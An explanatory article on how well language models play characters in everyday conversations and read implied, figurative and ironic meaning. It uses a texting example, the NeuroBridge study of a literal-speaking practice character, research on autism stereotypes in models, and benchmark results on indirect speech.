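# How Well Language Models Simulate Everyday Social Interactions, and Where They Fail

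## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a social interaction?

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a conversation, it can simulate the rest by writing what one or more of the participants say. People use such simulations for companionship, for game characters, for rehearsing a hard talk with a manager or a parent, and for testing other AI systems on artificial customers. It is hard to tell whether the simulated speakers behave as people would, partly because people leave so much of what they mean unsaid.

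Two friends, Maya and Tom, are texting on a weekday afternoon. Maya writes, "Any chance you're driving past the station around six?" Tom answers, "Snowed under till seven 🙃". Maya writes back, "Fine."

Maya's question is literally about Tom's route, but she is asking for a lift, so a cheerful "No, I'm not!" would answer the question and ignore the request. Tom's weather idiom means that he has too much work, and since the work lasts until seven, he is also turning her down, though he never writes "no". The emoji is harder to interpret. It may be rueful, soften the refusal, or be a small dig at Maya for asking again. She has to guess from what she knows of Tom, and if she can't tell, she would do well to avoid a reply that only works on one reading. Her "Fine." could be plain acceptance or annoyance. If Tom suspects annoyance, he should probably do something about it, such as apologise or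 offer to come at seven.

Each message requires comprehension (working out what the other person meant) and then production (saying something with the intended meaning and tone). A model playing Tom has to recognise the request and then refuse it the way Tom would, while a model playing Maya has to be able to stop after one word.

### Meaning more than the words say

The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, though her sentence doesn't literally say so. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same words would have told him something else. Barb's reply is also an indirect speech act, an utterance that performs one act by performing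 another. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a request phrased as a question, "Can you open the window?" Maya's question about the station works the same way.

Grice explained how listeners do this by proposing a cooperative principle, which holds that people generally contribute what the conversation requires at that point. Its four maxims are Quality (say only what you believe and have grounds for), Quantity (give as much information as the moment requires), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Listeners assume that the speaker is following the maxims and look for a meaning that fits. Tom's workload is irrelevant to Maya's question unless it bears on the lift, so she concludes that he can't come. Grice explained metaphor and irony as cases where a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the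 listener has to look for another meaning. Tom's mention of snow is a metaphor of this kind, since it is plainly false if taken literally.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature. Tom could add "but I can slip out for ten minutes" without contradicting himself, and his reply would no longer be a refusal. So the right reading of a message may change with the next one. The maxims also don't always pick out a single meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a difficulty for the theory, along with the fact that speakers often have goals other than efficient communication. Maya's roundabout question, for example, is polite because it lets Tom refuse without embarrassing either of them. For an ambiguous message like the upside-down face, a fair test would compare a model's guesses with the spread of human guesses, because a single answer key would penalise reasonable readings.

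### How a model comes to play Tom

To create Tom, someone writes a system prompt that describes him as thirty, overworked, fond of Maya, and inclined to write short messages. A system prompt is an instruction that precedes the conversation and that the other party usually doesn't see. The writer may also add a few example replies. The prompt and any examples make Tom a configured character, a role whose traits and manner of speaking someone has set in advance.

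*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the model then generates a reply. The model receives the instructions, the examples and Maya's message as one continuous document and produces a likely next token, which is a word, part of a word or an emoji. The surrounding software adds that token to the document and runs the model again until the reply is complete. It then adds Maya's next message and repeats the process. The transcript keeps growing while the description of Tom stays the same length, so the conversation increasingly defines the character, and a user can lead him to behave in ways his designer never intended. This is one cause of persona drift, a gradual departure from the configured character.

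Shanahan and colleagues compare the situation to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a model that has supposedly "thought of" an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reveal. Similarly, Tom's emoji may have no settled meaning until Maya asks about it. Shanahan and colleagues note that the comparison is limited, since a system that keeps hidden notes can write the object down. Many current models produce private reasoning before they reply.

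That account concerns the base model, the model produced by initial training on text. The models most people talk to have also gone through post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, by reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. If it is roughly right, a model playing Tom starts with a strong tendency to respond as the Assistant instead. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes the examples that developers use in post-training as selected for helpful, polished, structured answers that raters prefer, unlike Maya's "Fine."

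There is some direct evidence that post-training reduces a model's human likeness. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and measured how well models from three open families predicted each person's responses. Post-trained versions did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics (the study of how people process language). The average effects were small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This evidence bears on Tom only indirectly, because pressing keys in an experiment is different from texting a friend.

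*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) looks at conversation more directly. Naous and colleagues studied user simulators, which are models that play the human user in order to test or train another AI system, and found that better assistants were worse at simulating users. They also trained a small base model, UserLM-8b, on the human side of real conversations with ChatGPT, and it resembled real users much more closely. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, a model trained further on data from human experiments, also predicted people better, even on tasks new to it. So further training doesn't have to make a model less like a person, and the problem seems to lie in what developers currently train models to do.

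### Who writes whose lines

One model can write both Maya's and Tom's lines, as a novelist would. Two instances can take turns, each playing one character. Or a model can play Tom while a human plays Maya. All three setups produce a transcript that looks like a conversation, but the model's task is quite different in each.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared conversations written entirely by one model with conversations between separate instances, each playing one character. In one scene, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants Lena to take over, while Lena wants to rest. When GPT-3.5 wrote the whole scene, Naomi yawned, Lena noticed and asked about it, and the two ended up looking for a place to stop. When separate instances played the two women, Naomi asked outright to switch drivers, and both took long, considerate turns saying how well they understood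 each other. Human raters found the conversations written by one model more natural, and asking the separate instances to be brief did not easily fix their conversations.

The yawn is a good indirect hint, but there was no risk of Lena missing it, because the same model wrote both characters. When separate instances play the characters, a hint can be missed because each instance sees only its own character's private goals. This is called information asymmetry, where each speaker knows things that the other does not. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its long-windedness is poor evidence of how models behave in late 2026. The difference between the set-ups still matters, because a well-made script shows that a model can write a scene, which is weaker evidence that it can hold up one side of a conversation.

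Separate instances can be copies of the same model. In *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model plays every main character in a story, each from its own description, while another model decides who acts next and works out the consequences. Two characters may therefore have different histories and goals but share underlying tendencies.

When a model talks with a human, the developer controls only half of the conversation. People hint, mistype, change the subject and leave. They also smooth over a partner's mistakes, so a conversation may be pleasant in large part because of the human. A simulated partner that is unrealistically easy to talk to can also make a system look better than it is. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with coding and mathematics. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when an assistant model was prompted to play the users, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b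 played them. The prompted assistant stated its requests plainly, while UserLM-8b phrased them more as real users do.

### Four kinds of success

A researcher could show a model the exchange between Maya and Tom and ask what Tom meant. This measures interpretation, often with multiple-choice answers. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) takes this approach in its first experiment, comparing five models' readings of implied meaning with human readings, and examines users' opinions of the replies in later experiments. A researcher could instead have the model write Tom's reply and ask whether it suits the moment. With thousands of conversations, the researcher could check whether simulated Toms refuse, joke or answer in one word about as often as real people do. Another test could check whether the model still portrays Tom consistently after fifty messages. Predicting a population's survey answers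 is a different task, since the multiple-choice questions in *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) each stand alone, with no conversation partner to respond.

Interpretation is the easiest of these to score. Suitable replies are much harder to score because many different replies can be suitable. Ma and colleagues note that automatic scores, such as those that count words shared with a reference answer, can miss qualities like politeness, so researchers still need human raters for them. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies now use a model judge, a language model that rates or labels conversations in their place. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to score how far characters achieved their goals and human raters to score naturalness. A model judge's value depends on how closely it agrees with people about the quality it rates, so Zhang and colleagues calibrated theirs against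 labels they made by hand.

The evidence suggests that these measures are not even rough substitutes for one another. A model can score almost perfectly on interpretation and still predict behaviour badly. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave models short stories and asked what a character believed and what the character would do next. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, which suggests that it often failed to use information it could supply when asked. These numbers shouldn't be generalised to all models, because the largest model in the study had 20 billion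 parameters and the gap was small or even reversed on some other tests.

Language models can also be better at judging replies than at writing them. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on both skills using the same items. For example, when asked "How old is the current king of France?", a competent speaker points out that France has no king, and a competent judge can tell whether an answer did so. Many of the models were better judges than speakers, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict answering it correctly. The gap varied by task and was especially wide for questions that rest on a false assumption, like the one about the king. On two of the three tasks, "speaking" meant filling in a single missing word, so the study doesn't closely resemble free conversation. People also generally understand more than they can produce,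 so the gap alone doesn't make a model unlike people. Still, a model that judges Tom's messages well may not be able to write them.

Believable individual replies don't guarantee realistic frequencies. A simulated user who opens with a clear, complete request is believable, but a thousand who all open that way are not. Naous and colleagues measured how varied the wording of opening messages was, and found that real users scored 94%, UserLM-8b about the same, and GPT-4o playing a user 74%. Realistic frequencies don't guarantee believable replies either, since a model could write "Fine." as often as people do but at the wrong moments. Naous and colleagues also checked whether simulators ended conversations where the real users had.

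In the plainest sense, staying in character means keeping to one's side of the conversation. Naous and colleagues tested this by having a simulated user ask a question, having the assistant say that it didn't know, and checking whether the "user" then supplied the answer. In a more demanding sense, the character should affect what happens. Zhang and colleagues replayed 40 stories with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and interviewed the characters along the way. The answers fitted the assigned descriptions well, averaging between 87 and 96 out of 100. But when the researchers removed the description at each decision, about three times in four the model still chose an action that the character could have taken. Descriptions were no more likely to change the choices of characters with better interview scores. One character's description put her own supremacy above any moral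 restraint. She affirmed this perfectly in every interview but backed down at a decisive moment, just as the model did without the description.

A patient, considerate Tom would therefore be a poor test, because a model might behave that way whatever its instructions were. An impatient Tom would be a better test. Even a consistent, distinctive Tom might not behave like any particular person. When Binz and colleagues gave models details about each participant, such as age, education and questionnaire results, the models' predictions of that participant's responses hardly changed. A model could play an overworked friend convincingly for an hour and still predict poorly what Maya's actual friend would have typed.

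## What went right and wrong when a model played a direct, literal character?

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Wigdor and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people practise texting with a character who is direct and takes language literally. That style is common among autistic people, though far from universal. Autism is a developmental condition marked by differences in communication, sensory processing and social behaviour. The site is meant for neurotypical people, which here means people who aren't autistic.

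Most communication tools in this area are designed to help the autistic person adapt. *TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024) tested one such tool, a texting app built on GPT-4, with eight autistic participants. The app explained the tone, idioms and emoji in incoming messages, predicted how a recipient would react to a draft, and suggested softer wording for drafts it classed as blunt. In part of the study, GPT-4 also played a friend called Ben, with instructions to use sarcasm, figurative language, jokes and emoji, which made Ben roughly the opposite of the NeuroBridge character.

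Participants rated the app's readings of tone and meaning 6.5 out of 7 for correctness, but rated its suggested messages only 3 out of 7 for feeling like their own. This gap fits the wider pattern in which models interpret better than they write in someone's voice. The first score is probably too high, though, because GPT-4 was often explaining figurative language it had written itself. Two of the eight participants wanted something aimed at neurotypical people as well, and one said they needed to "meet me halfway".

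### The double empathy problem

The argument that both people should adapt to each other comes from Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*. Psychologists have often explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Milton argues that these difficulties reflect a "double empathy problem", in which two people with very different outlooks and ways of communicating misread each other, so the trouble lies in their interaction rather than in either person.

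Suppose someone asks, "Can you open the window?" and the other person says "Yes" but stays seated. The asker may think the reply obtuse or rude, while the person who answered may wonder what was wrong with a truthful answer. Milton adds that such breakdowns are unusual for neurotypical people, but autistic people experience them all the time and have to learn how neurotypical people think in order to get by. Few neurotypical people have a comparable need to learn about autistic people.

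The evidence for the double empathy theory is mixed. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), members of the general public watched videos of people recounting emotional events and found it harder to follow the emotions of autistic narrators. But Crompton, Foster and colleagues failed to reproduce a well-known result in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025). In the original experiment, 72 people passed a story along in chains, and more detail was lost in chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people. In the new experiment, with 311 people at three sites, mixed chains did no worse than the others. Livingston and colleagues object in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confuse it with several others. *In defense of the double empathy problem hypothesis* is a published reply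 to this criticism.

NeuroBridge relies on a modest version of the theory, which claims only that some everyday messages have two reasonable readings and that the sender can help by choosing clearer words. Accepting that claim changes what counts as a good simulation. A test of interpretation would normally mark a literal reading as a mistake, but here it is part of the role.

### How the character works

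Haroon and colleagues chose four kinds of misunderstanding from earlier research and checked them with autistic advisers.

| Scenario | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech act | "Can you open the window?" | A question about whether it is possible, or a request |
| Figurative expression | "She has a chip on her shoulder." | Something is on her shoulder, or she holds a grudge |
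| Emoji with variable meanings | "That presentation was on 🔥 man" | Praise, or sarcasm about a poor presentation |
| Misperceived bluntness | "I don't like your idea at all." | A neutral opinion, or harsh criticism |

The conversation uses a chain of components, each a language model with its own prompt. The user enters a first name, pronouns and a topic of interest, and the scenario generator invents a character and a setting to match. The user then types a message, the message options generator rewrites it in three ways, two of which could cause a misunderstanding, and the user picks one to send. The response generator writes the reply, in which the character asks for clarification if the chosen message was unclear and otherwise continues the conversation. Finally, the feedback generator explains why the choice was good or bad.

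The bluntness scenario reverses the roles. The character sends a curt message, and the user chooses among three replies. Two of them express offence, and if the user picks either one, the character explains that it meant no harm.

Three autistic students at the researchers' university, Tufts, advised on the design in three one-hour meetings. They prompted an important change by saying that the character should ask "Do you mean X or Y?" when a message is unclear, instead of settling on one meaning, because asking is closer to how they handle uncertainty themselves. They also confirmed that two of the three options in the simulated scenarios could mislead, and that the character's blunt messages resembled ones that had got them into trouble with other people.

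Haroon and colleagues didn't mention autism in any of the prompts because they feared the word would bring out the models' biases. They wrote sample options, interpretations and feedback for each scenario and put these in the prompts for the model to imitate, a technique known as few-shot learning. They didn't tell the model to act autistic or to give feedback from an autistic person's point of view.

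The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did every job except writing the message options for the emoji scenario. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, wrote those because it did so better than GPT-4o. Both models are more than two years old and well behind those of late 2026, so their failures are worth checking for in newer systems but may not persist.

### An exchange about a vision model

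In the example that Haroon and colleagues present in full, a user called Mark chooses machine learning as his topic. NeuroBridge gives him a new friend, Julia, who is keen on the subject and asks what he wants to know. Mark types, "How can I speed up a vision model running on an embedded device?" A vision model is a program that processes images, and an embedded device is a small built-in computer, such as the one in a security camera.

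NeuroBridge offers Mark three versions of a question. One is about what methods can speed up the model, another begins "Is there a way to", and the last begins "Do you know how to". Mark sends "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?"

Julia replies by asking whether Mark wants to know if it is technically possible or is looking for specific methods. A panel then shows Mark that Julia might have taken his message as a yes-or-no question or as a request for advice. It recommends the version about methods and gives the reason it is clearer. It also supplies a follow-up for him to send, in which he apologises for being unclear and asks which methods Julia would recommend.

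If Mark had chosen the version about methods, Julia would have answered by suggesting quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, or pruning, which removes parts that contribute little, and asking whether he had tried either. The panel would then have praised his directness and explained that the other two versions might have gotten him only a "yes".

Julia's clarifying question is well done: it is short and casual, and it names both possible meanings. It also shows that playing a literal character takes more than literal understanding. A speaker who noticed only the surface question would have said "yes". To produce Julia's question, the model has to detect the implied request without assuming it was intended. The advisers' "X or Y" rule therefore makes Julia more careful about ambiguity than unaware of it.

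Oddly, though, Mark's original message was already clear. "How can I" asks for methods, and the ambiguity appeared only when NeuroBridge rewrote the question. The site creates a misunderstanding so that it can teach from it, then corrects Mark for it. That is a reasonable exercise, but it is easier for the model than ordinary conversation, where nobody has planted the ambiguity in advance. The apology is also awkward, because the double empathy problem is supposed to be mutual and only Mark has to say sorry, although Julia does her share by asking.

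### What twelve users thought of it

Haroon and colleagues tested NeuroBridge on twelve neurotypical people from the Tufts campus, eleven aged 18 to 24 and one aged 25 to 34. They chose three people with no knowledge of autistic communication, three with a passing acquaintance with it, three with a basic understanding, and three with in-depth knowledge or experience. After two practice messages, each person went through every scenario twice while thinking aloud, then gave an interview and rated eleven statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Each session took about ninety minutes.

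Participants rated the simulation favourably. They gave 5.50 to the statement that the character's responses felt natural and realistic, and one called the character "almost creepily realistic". They gave 5.83 to the statement that the simulation helped them recognise differences in communication style. They strongly preferred it to blogs and videos about autism (5.92) and thought it would influence how they talked to autistic people in future (5.58).

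The realism score calls for some caution. With twelve participants and a standard deviation of 1.45, the confidence interval would run from about 4.6 to 6.4 even if they had been a random sample, which they were not. More importantly, many of these neurotypical students could judge whether Julia sounds like a person texting but had little basis for judging whether she sounds like an autistic person. The opinions of the three with in-depth knowledge are more informative. One of them, who has an autistic sister, said the simulation was probably as close as one could get to the real thing, but stressed that it couldn't replace hearing from autistic people. The advisers' approval of the character's manner is not an independent test, because they had helped to shape it.

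The claim that people learned something has slightly better support. When a scenario came up again, most participants picked the most appropriate message and cited earlier feedback to explain why. They may have learned a useful habit, or they may have worked out that the most explicit option is always the right answer. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on self-reports and had no objective measures from before and after. The study also had no comparison group, and nobody observed the participants talking to an autistic person afterwards.

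A study like this is more convincing about failures than about successes. If the emoji baffle six people out of twelve, something is wrong with the emoji, even if the rate would differ in a larger sample.

### Where the simulation broke down

Those six participants said that the emoji in the message options often seemed random or unconnected to the text. One described a crystal ball and an alien as "super, super, weird" and understood why they were there only after sending the message and reading the feedback. Another suspected that some of the emoji would confuse neurotypical people just as much. The scenario called for an emoji that a neurotypical person would naturally send and an autistic person might reasonably question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the better of the two models at this task, often chose one that would puzzle anybody. The benchmarks discussed later address how well newer models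 choose emoji.

The bluntness scenario failed in the opposite way, by being too mild. Five participants found that the character's supposedly blunt messages sometimes came across as neutral, factual or reasonable, so they were surprised to be offered replies such as "What's with the attitude?" The models' general bias towards politeness may be partly responsible. But the advisers had recognised the tone as one that sometimes drew hostile reactions in real life, and the scenario is about harmless messages that still give offence. The participants also knew that they were in an exercise on autistic communication, which would make most people more charitable than they are with a curt colleague. So the messages may have been accurate, and the mistake may have been to assume that every user would feel insulted.

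In one conversation the character contradicted itself. It offered to tell a participant about its interesting experiences, then said they were not interesting and asked why the participant wanted to know. A blunt person might call their own experiences dull, but would be unlikely to do so right after calling them interesting. Haroon and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the model's difficulty in keeping the conversation coherent. The design may have made this worse, because the scenario required a blunt message at a set moment whether or not the conversation had led up to one.

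The literal character also used a metaphor once or twice, which broke its configured style. The participant who noticed was pleased, though, because it showed that someone who prefers literal language can still use figures of speech, and so made the portrayal less of a caricature. Human speakers aren't perfectly consistent either. The study was too short to measure persona drift, including whether such lapses become more frequent over time.

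Haroon and colleagues report that failures often occurred because one component depended on another. If the message options didn't capture the intended ambiguity, the feedback generator still had to explain why they were confusing, and it struggled to do so convincingly. With the alien emoji, for instance, a later step had to justify a poor choice made at the second step. Similarly, a mild message from the character led to replies that took offence at nothing, and then to feedback about an offence the user had never felt. This may help explain why all the defensive reactions to feedback came in the bluntness scenario. One participant, whose character was called Autumn, complained that it felt like "playing to Autumn's whims".

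Dividing a job into smaller tasks usually improves a language model's work, and Haroon and colleagues judged that most of the tasks went well. They didn't count the errors or compare the chain with a single prompt that did everything, so their study can't show whether dividing the job did more harm than good. It does show that testing each component on good input isn't enough. A feedback generator that explains sensible options well may produce nonsense in the same assured tone when the options are bad.

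### Why users accepted the portrayal

Participants often excused these errors. When the feedback offered a strange interpretation, some supposed it might be valid because so much in conversation is open to interpretation. Several who were at first sceptical of anything made by AI came to trust the feedback because its explanations seemed logical. People who knew little about autism trusted it especially readily. They have the most to learn from a good portrayal, but they are also the least able to tell when the portrayal is wrong. One participant was open to the feedback because they didn't consider themselves knowledgeable.

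Some participants drew the wrong lesson. One with no prior knowledge of autistic communication concluded that the character's reading comprehension was "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors too literally. On average, participants agreed strongly that autism is a social difference that others need to understand (6.42), but they also agreed that autistic people can benefit from social skills training, including in nuanced language (5.33). The two views are compatible, but the second is somewhat at odds with a tool designed to shift some of the work of communication onto neurotypical people.

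Two participants wondered whether the AI was underestimating autistic people, since it treated a thumbs-up or flame emoji as hard to understand. The advisers had already reviewed similar examples, including one with a basic emoji, and had said that things that seem simple can be confusing in context. For example, a flame after "That presentation was" could be praise or mockery, even to someone who knows what the emoji depicts. One of the autistic participants in the TwIPS study gave a similar example, the skull emoji that people use to mean laughter.

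One experiment found a limited difference in how autistic and non-autistic adults read emoji. Hand, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Emoji Identification and Emoji Effects on Sentence Emotionality*, asked 31 adults with an autism diagnosis and 57 without to match face emoji to six emotions. The autistic group chose the expected emotion 78% of the time and the other group 86%. The groups differed on sad, fearful and surprised faces but not reliably on happy, disgusted or angry ones. Hand and colleagues point out that an unexpected answer may mean that someone uses the emoji differently, not that they can't read it. The experiment showed faces on their own, so it provides little evidence about a flame or a thumbs-up at the end of a message. The advisers were therefore right that such emoji can confuse people, and the two participants had reason to worry about a character who seems to be confused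 by them all the time. NeuroBridge had dropped the ordinary turns between scenarios to save time, so users rarely saw the character simply understand something.

### What the word "autistic" does to a model

Haroon and colleagues kept autism out of the prompts to avoid relying on whatever the model associates with the word. A later paper, *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what those associations are. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play four college students with a group assignment due at five o'clock. In each run, they added "autistic" to one student's list of traits and told the others. They ran 120 simulations, rotating the label among the students, and had the model answer interview questions in character after each conversation.

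Non-autistic students reported difficulties with an autistic partner 58% of the time and with a non-autistic partner 43% of the time. In 77% of interviews, they said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic students barely noticed different treatment (2.2 out of 10) and rated how others treated them at 9.2. In their explanations, the non-autistic students were patient and supportive, and the autistic students were anxious, easily overwhelmed and grateful for help. One answer suggested that a messy table with papers and coffee cups might make it hard for the autistic student to concentrate. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent. This is close to the reverse of the double empathy problem, since the autistic students have difficulties that the non-autistic students solve.

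Some of these figures are weaker than they look, because many of the questions asked about difficulties or treatment "because of" autism, which encourages a model to report some. The comparison between 58% and 43% is sounder, because that question didn't mention autism. All the answers came from interviews, and what a simulated character says in an interview can differ from how it acts, as with the story characters in the previous section. Park and colleagues also tested only one model, and they caution against applying the result to others.

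The autism label does affect other models, at least when they give advice. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day, and collected 345,000 responses. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised against social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. To check whether stereotypes explained the shift, the researchers compared it with the effect of users stating a stereotypical trait directly, such as being introverted. Four of the twelve stereotypes they tested appeared in most of the models. The eleven autistic people they interviewed disagreed about whether such advice was supportive or infantilising, so a change in advice isn't necessarily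 harmful. Still, a character defined only by the label might turn down invitations its designer didn't intend it to refuse.

Models asked directly for an autistic voice can also fail to produce one. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, had ten small open models rewrite Reddit sentences as an autistic person and again as a neurotypical one. Mistral NeMo could produce the neurotypical version, but when asked for the autistic one it often returned the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" with nothing after it. Dolphin Mistral invented new content to suit each audience. Other models described the task instead of doing it. Rizvi and colleagues read this as evidence that safety training has left models without a usable picture of autistic communication. That conclusion goes further than the results allow, because the largest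 model had only 20 billion parameters, several could barely do the task, and the measured differences between the two voices were small.

Given these studies, it is sensible to describe a manner of speaking and give examples of it, as NeuroBridge does, instead of naming a group and leaving the model to fill in the rest. However, nobody has tested NeuroBridge with and without the word "autistic" in its prompts, and Haroon and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Their method also still risks stereotyping, because the examples come from somebody's idea of how autistic people talk. Although the model never saw the word "autistic", the instructions told users to choose messages based on their understanding of autistic communication, so some of them took whatever Julia found confusing to be a fact about autism. Participants suggested adding several characters with different styles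 and linking to first-hand accounts by autistic people.

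## Do models grasp and convey meaning that is implied, figurative or ironic?

The model playing Julia had to detect an implied request before Julia could ask whether Mark had meant one. Researchers have been testing this ability for several years, usually by giving a model a short exchange and asking what the speaker meant. Recent models do well when the reply itself points to the meaning. They do worse on silence, sarcasm and remarks from real conversation, though some of the lowest published scores are probably due more to the tests than to the models.

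### Indirect answers

*Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of implied meaning. Ami asks John, "Can you make a cake?" and he replies, "Can birds fly?" Taken literally, his reply is a question about birds. But Ami expects a yes or no, so she looks for a way his reply could answer her question. Everyone knows that birds can fly, so he must mean that the answer to her question is just as obviously yes.

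A model can go wrong at any of these steps. It might point out that penguins can't fly, or decide that John has changed the subject. It might also work out that John means "yes" but miss that he is teasing Ami by suggesting she shouldn't have needed to ask.

In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues built an early test from exchanges like this one. Models had to classify each indirect answer as yes or no, and the results depended significantly on the model's kind of post-training. The yes-or-no format makes scoring easy but can't distinguish a model that detects John's teasing from one that doesn't.

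The first experiment in *Implicature in Interaction* tested whether models could recognize when a message called for information, guidance or acknowledgement of a feeling. Someone who writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", for instance, is implicitly asking for help. The researchers wrote 30 messages and had 51 people and five models classify them. GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, two small open models on 16 and 15, and GPT-3.5 on 10, the number expected from guessing.

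The human participants did not agree very closely with one another. On the median message, 72% of them chose the most popular answer, so GPT-4o sided with the majority more reliably than a typical participant did. Matching the majority is a slightly different skill from reading messages as people do. GPT-4 matched the majority less often than GPT-4o, but its scores followed the spread of human answers more closely in all three categories.

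*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) is a more recent test and includes a model closer to those of late 2026. It reports that people recognised 91% of the conversational implicatures in a set of artificial examples, while the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, recognised 81%. On naturally occurring examples, people recognised 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%. Every other model did worse than random guessing on the naturally occurring examples.

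The drop would make sense if real speakers leave more unsaid than invented ones. An invented example has to include whatever the reader needs to solve it, but friends can rely on years of shared history. People reading a stranger's conversation also lack some of that history, which may be why their score fell too.

On two other kinds of implicature, the best models did at least as well as people. One was scalar implicature, in which a weak word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. If a guest says she ate some of the biscuits, listeners usually infer she didn't eat all of them. Gemma 3 27B matched the perfect human score on these items. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also scored perfectly when the researchers hid the speaker's words. They could evidently work out the expected answers from general knowledge, so a perfect score on these items is weak evidence that a model understood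 what the speaker implied.

### Replies without words

For *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) wrote exchanges in which one person responds only with silence, an emoji or a gesture, and gave models five interpretations to choose from. In one exchange, A asks for help moving house at the weekend and B replies with a row of dots. The correct interpretation is that B is refusing indirectly. In another, A demands ten pages of a report every day and B points to a broken laptop.

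Eo and Lim tested how well fifteen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and six students understood replies given as a gesture, an emoji or silence. The students scored 91%. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 76%, OpenAI's o3 73%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% and GPT-4o 46%. The models averaged 67% on gestures, 51% on emoji and 45% on silence. When the reply was an indirect answer in words, such as "Oh, my legs hurt", twelve of the fifteen models scored 88% or more.

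In the three models whose errors Eo and Lim examined, more than half of the wrong choices were vague descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." That description is true, but it leaves out whether B will carry boxes on Saturday. The models may have misjudged which true statement the question required, and not only what B meant.

Two further results fit that explanation. A few worked examples, which show what sort of answer counts, improved the larger models considerably, o3 most of all. When Eo and Lim told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score fell by more than 30 percentage points, to below the 20% expected from guessing. A score below chance means the model was consistently choosing some other answer, and GPT-4o often chose the literal description. But the students needed no examples, and working out which of several true answers somebody wants is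 a large part of understanding implied meaning, so the models' errors are still partly failures of understanding.

The instructions also told everyone to assume that both people were engaging faithfully in the conversation. Eo and Lim retested four models without that sentence, and all four did worse. In real conversations, there is no such guarantee. If Tom doesn't answer Maya's text, he may be refusing, or he may have left his phone in another room, so a model playing Maya would often be right to wait.

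### Sarcasm and passive aggression

Some of the lowest scores in this area come from *CEI* (Contextual Emotional Inference; Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026). It contains 300 scenarios, 60 for each of five forms of indirect speech. Each scenario describes a situation and the relationship between two people, then quotes a remark. The model has to choose the speaker's main emotion from eight options: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Three students labelled every scenario.

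| Form of indirect speech | Example | Average accuracy of seven models | Agreement among students (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm or irony | "Oh sure, because that went well last time." | 15.2% | 0.25 |
| Passive aggression | "No, no, I'll do it myself. Again." | 16.0% | 0.22 |
| Strategic politeness | "That's certainly one approach." | 25.5% | 0.20 |
| Mixed signals | "I'm fine" (said with tears) | 22.1% | 0.16 |
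| Deflection | "Anyway, how about that weather?" | 21.2% | 0.06 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, so the students agreed only weakly on everything.

Llama 3.1 70B did best overall, choosing the labelled emotion 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both scored about 19%, and random guessing would give 12.5%. Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with a human figure of 54% and conclude that models have a major gap in understanding indirect speech. They also infer that models fail differently from people, because the models did worst on sarcasm, the form on which the students agreed most.

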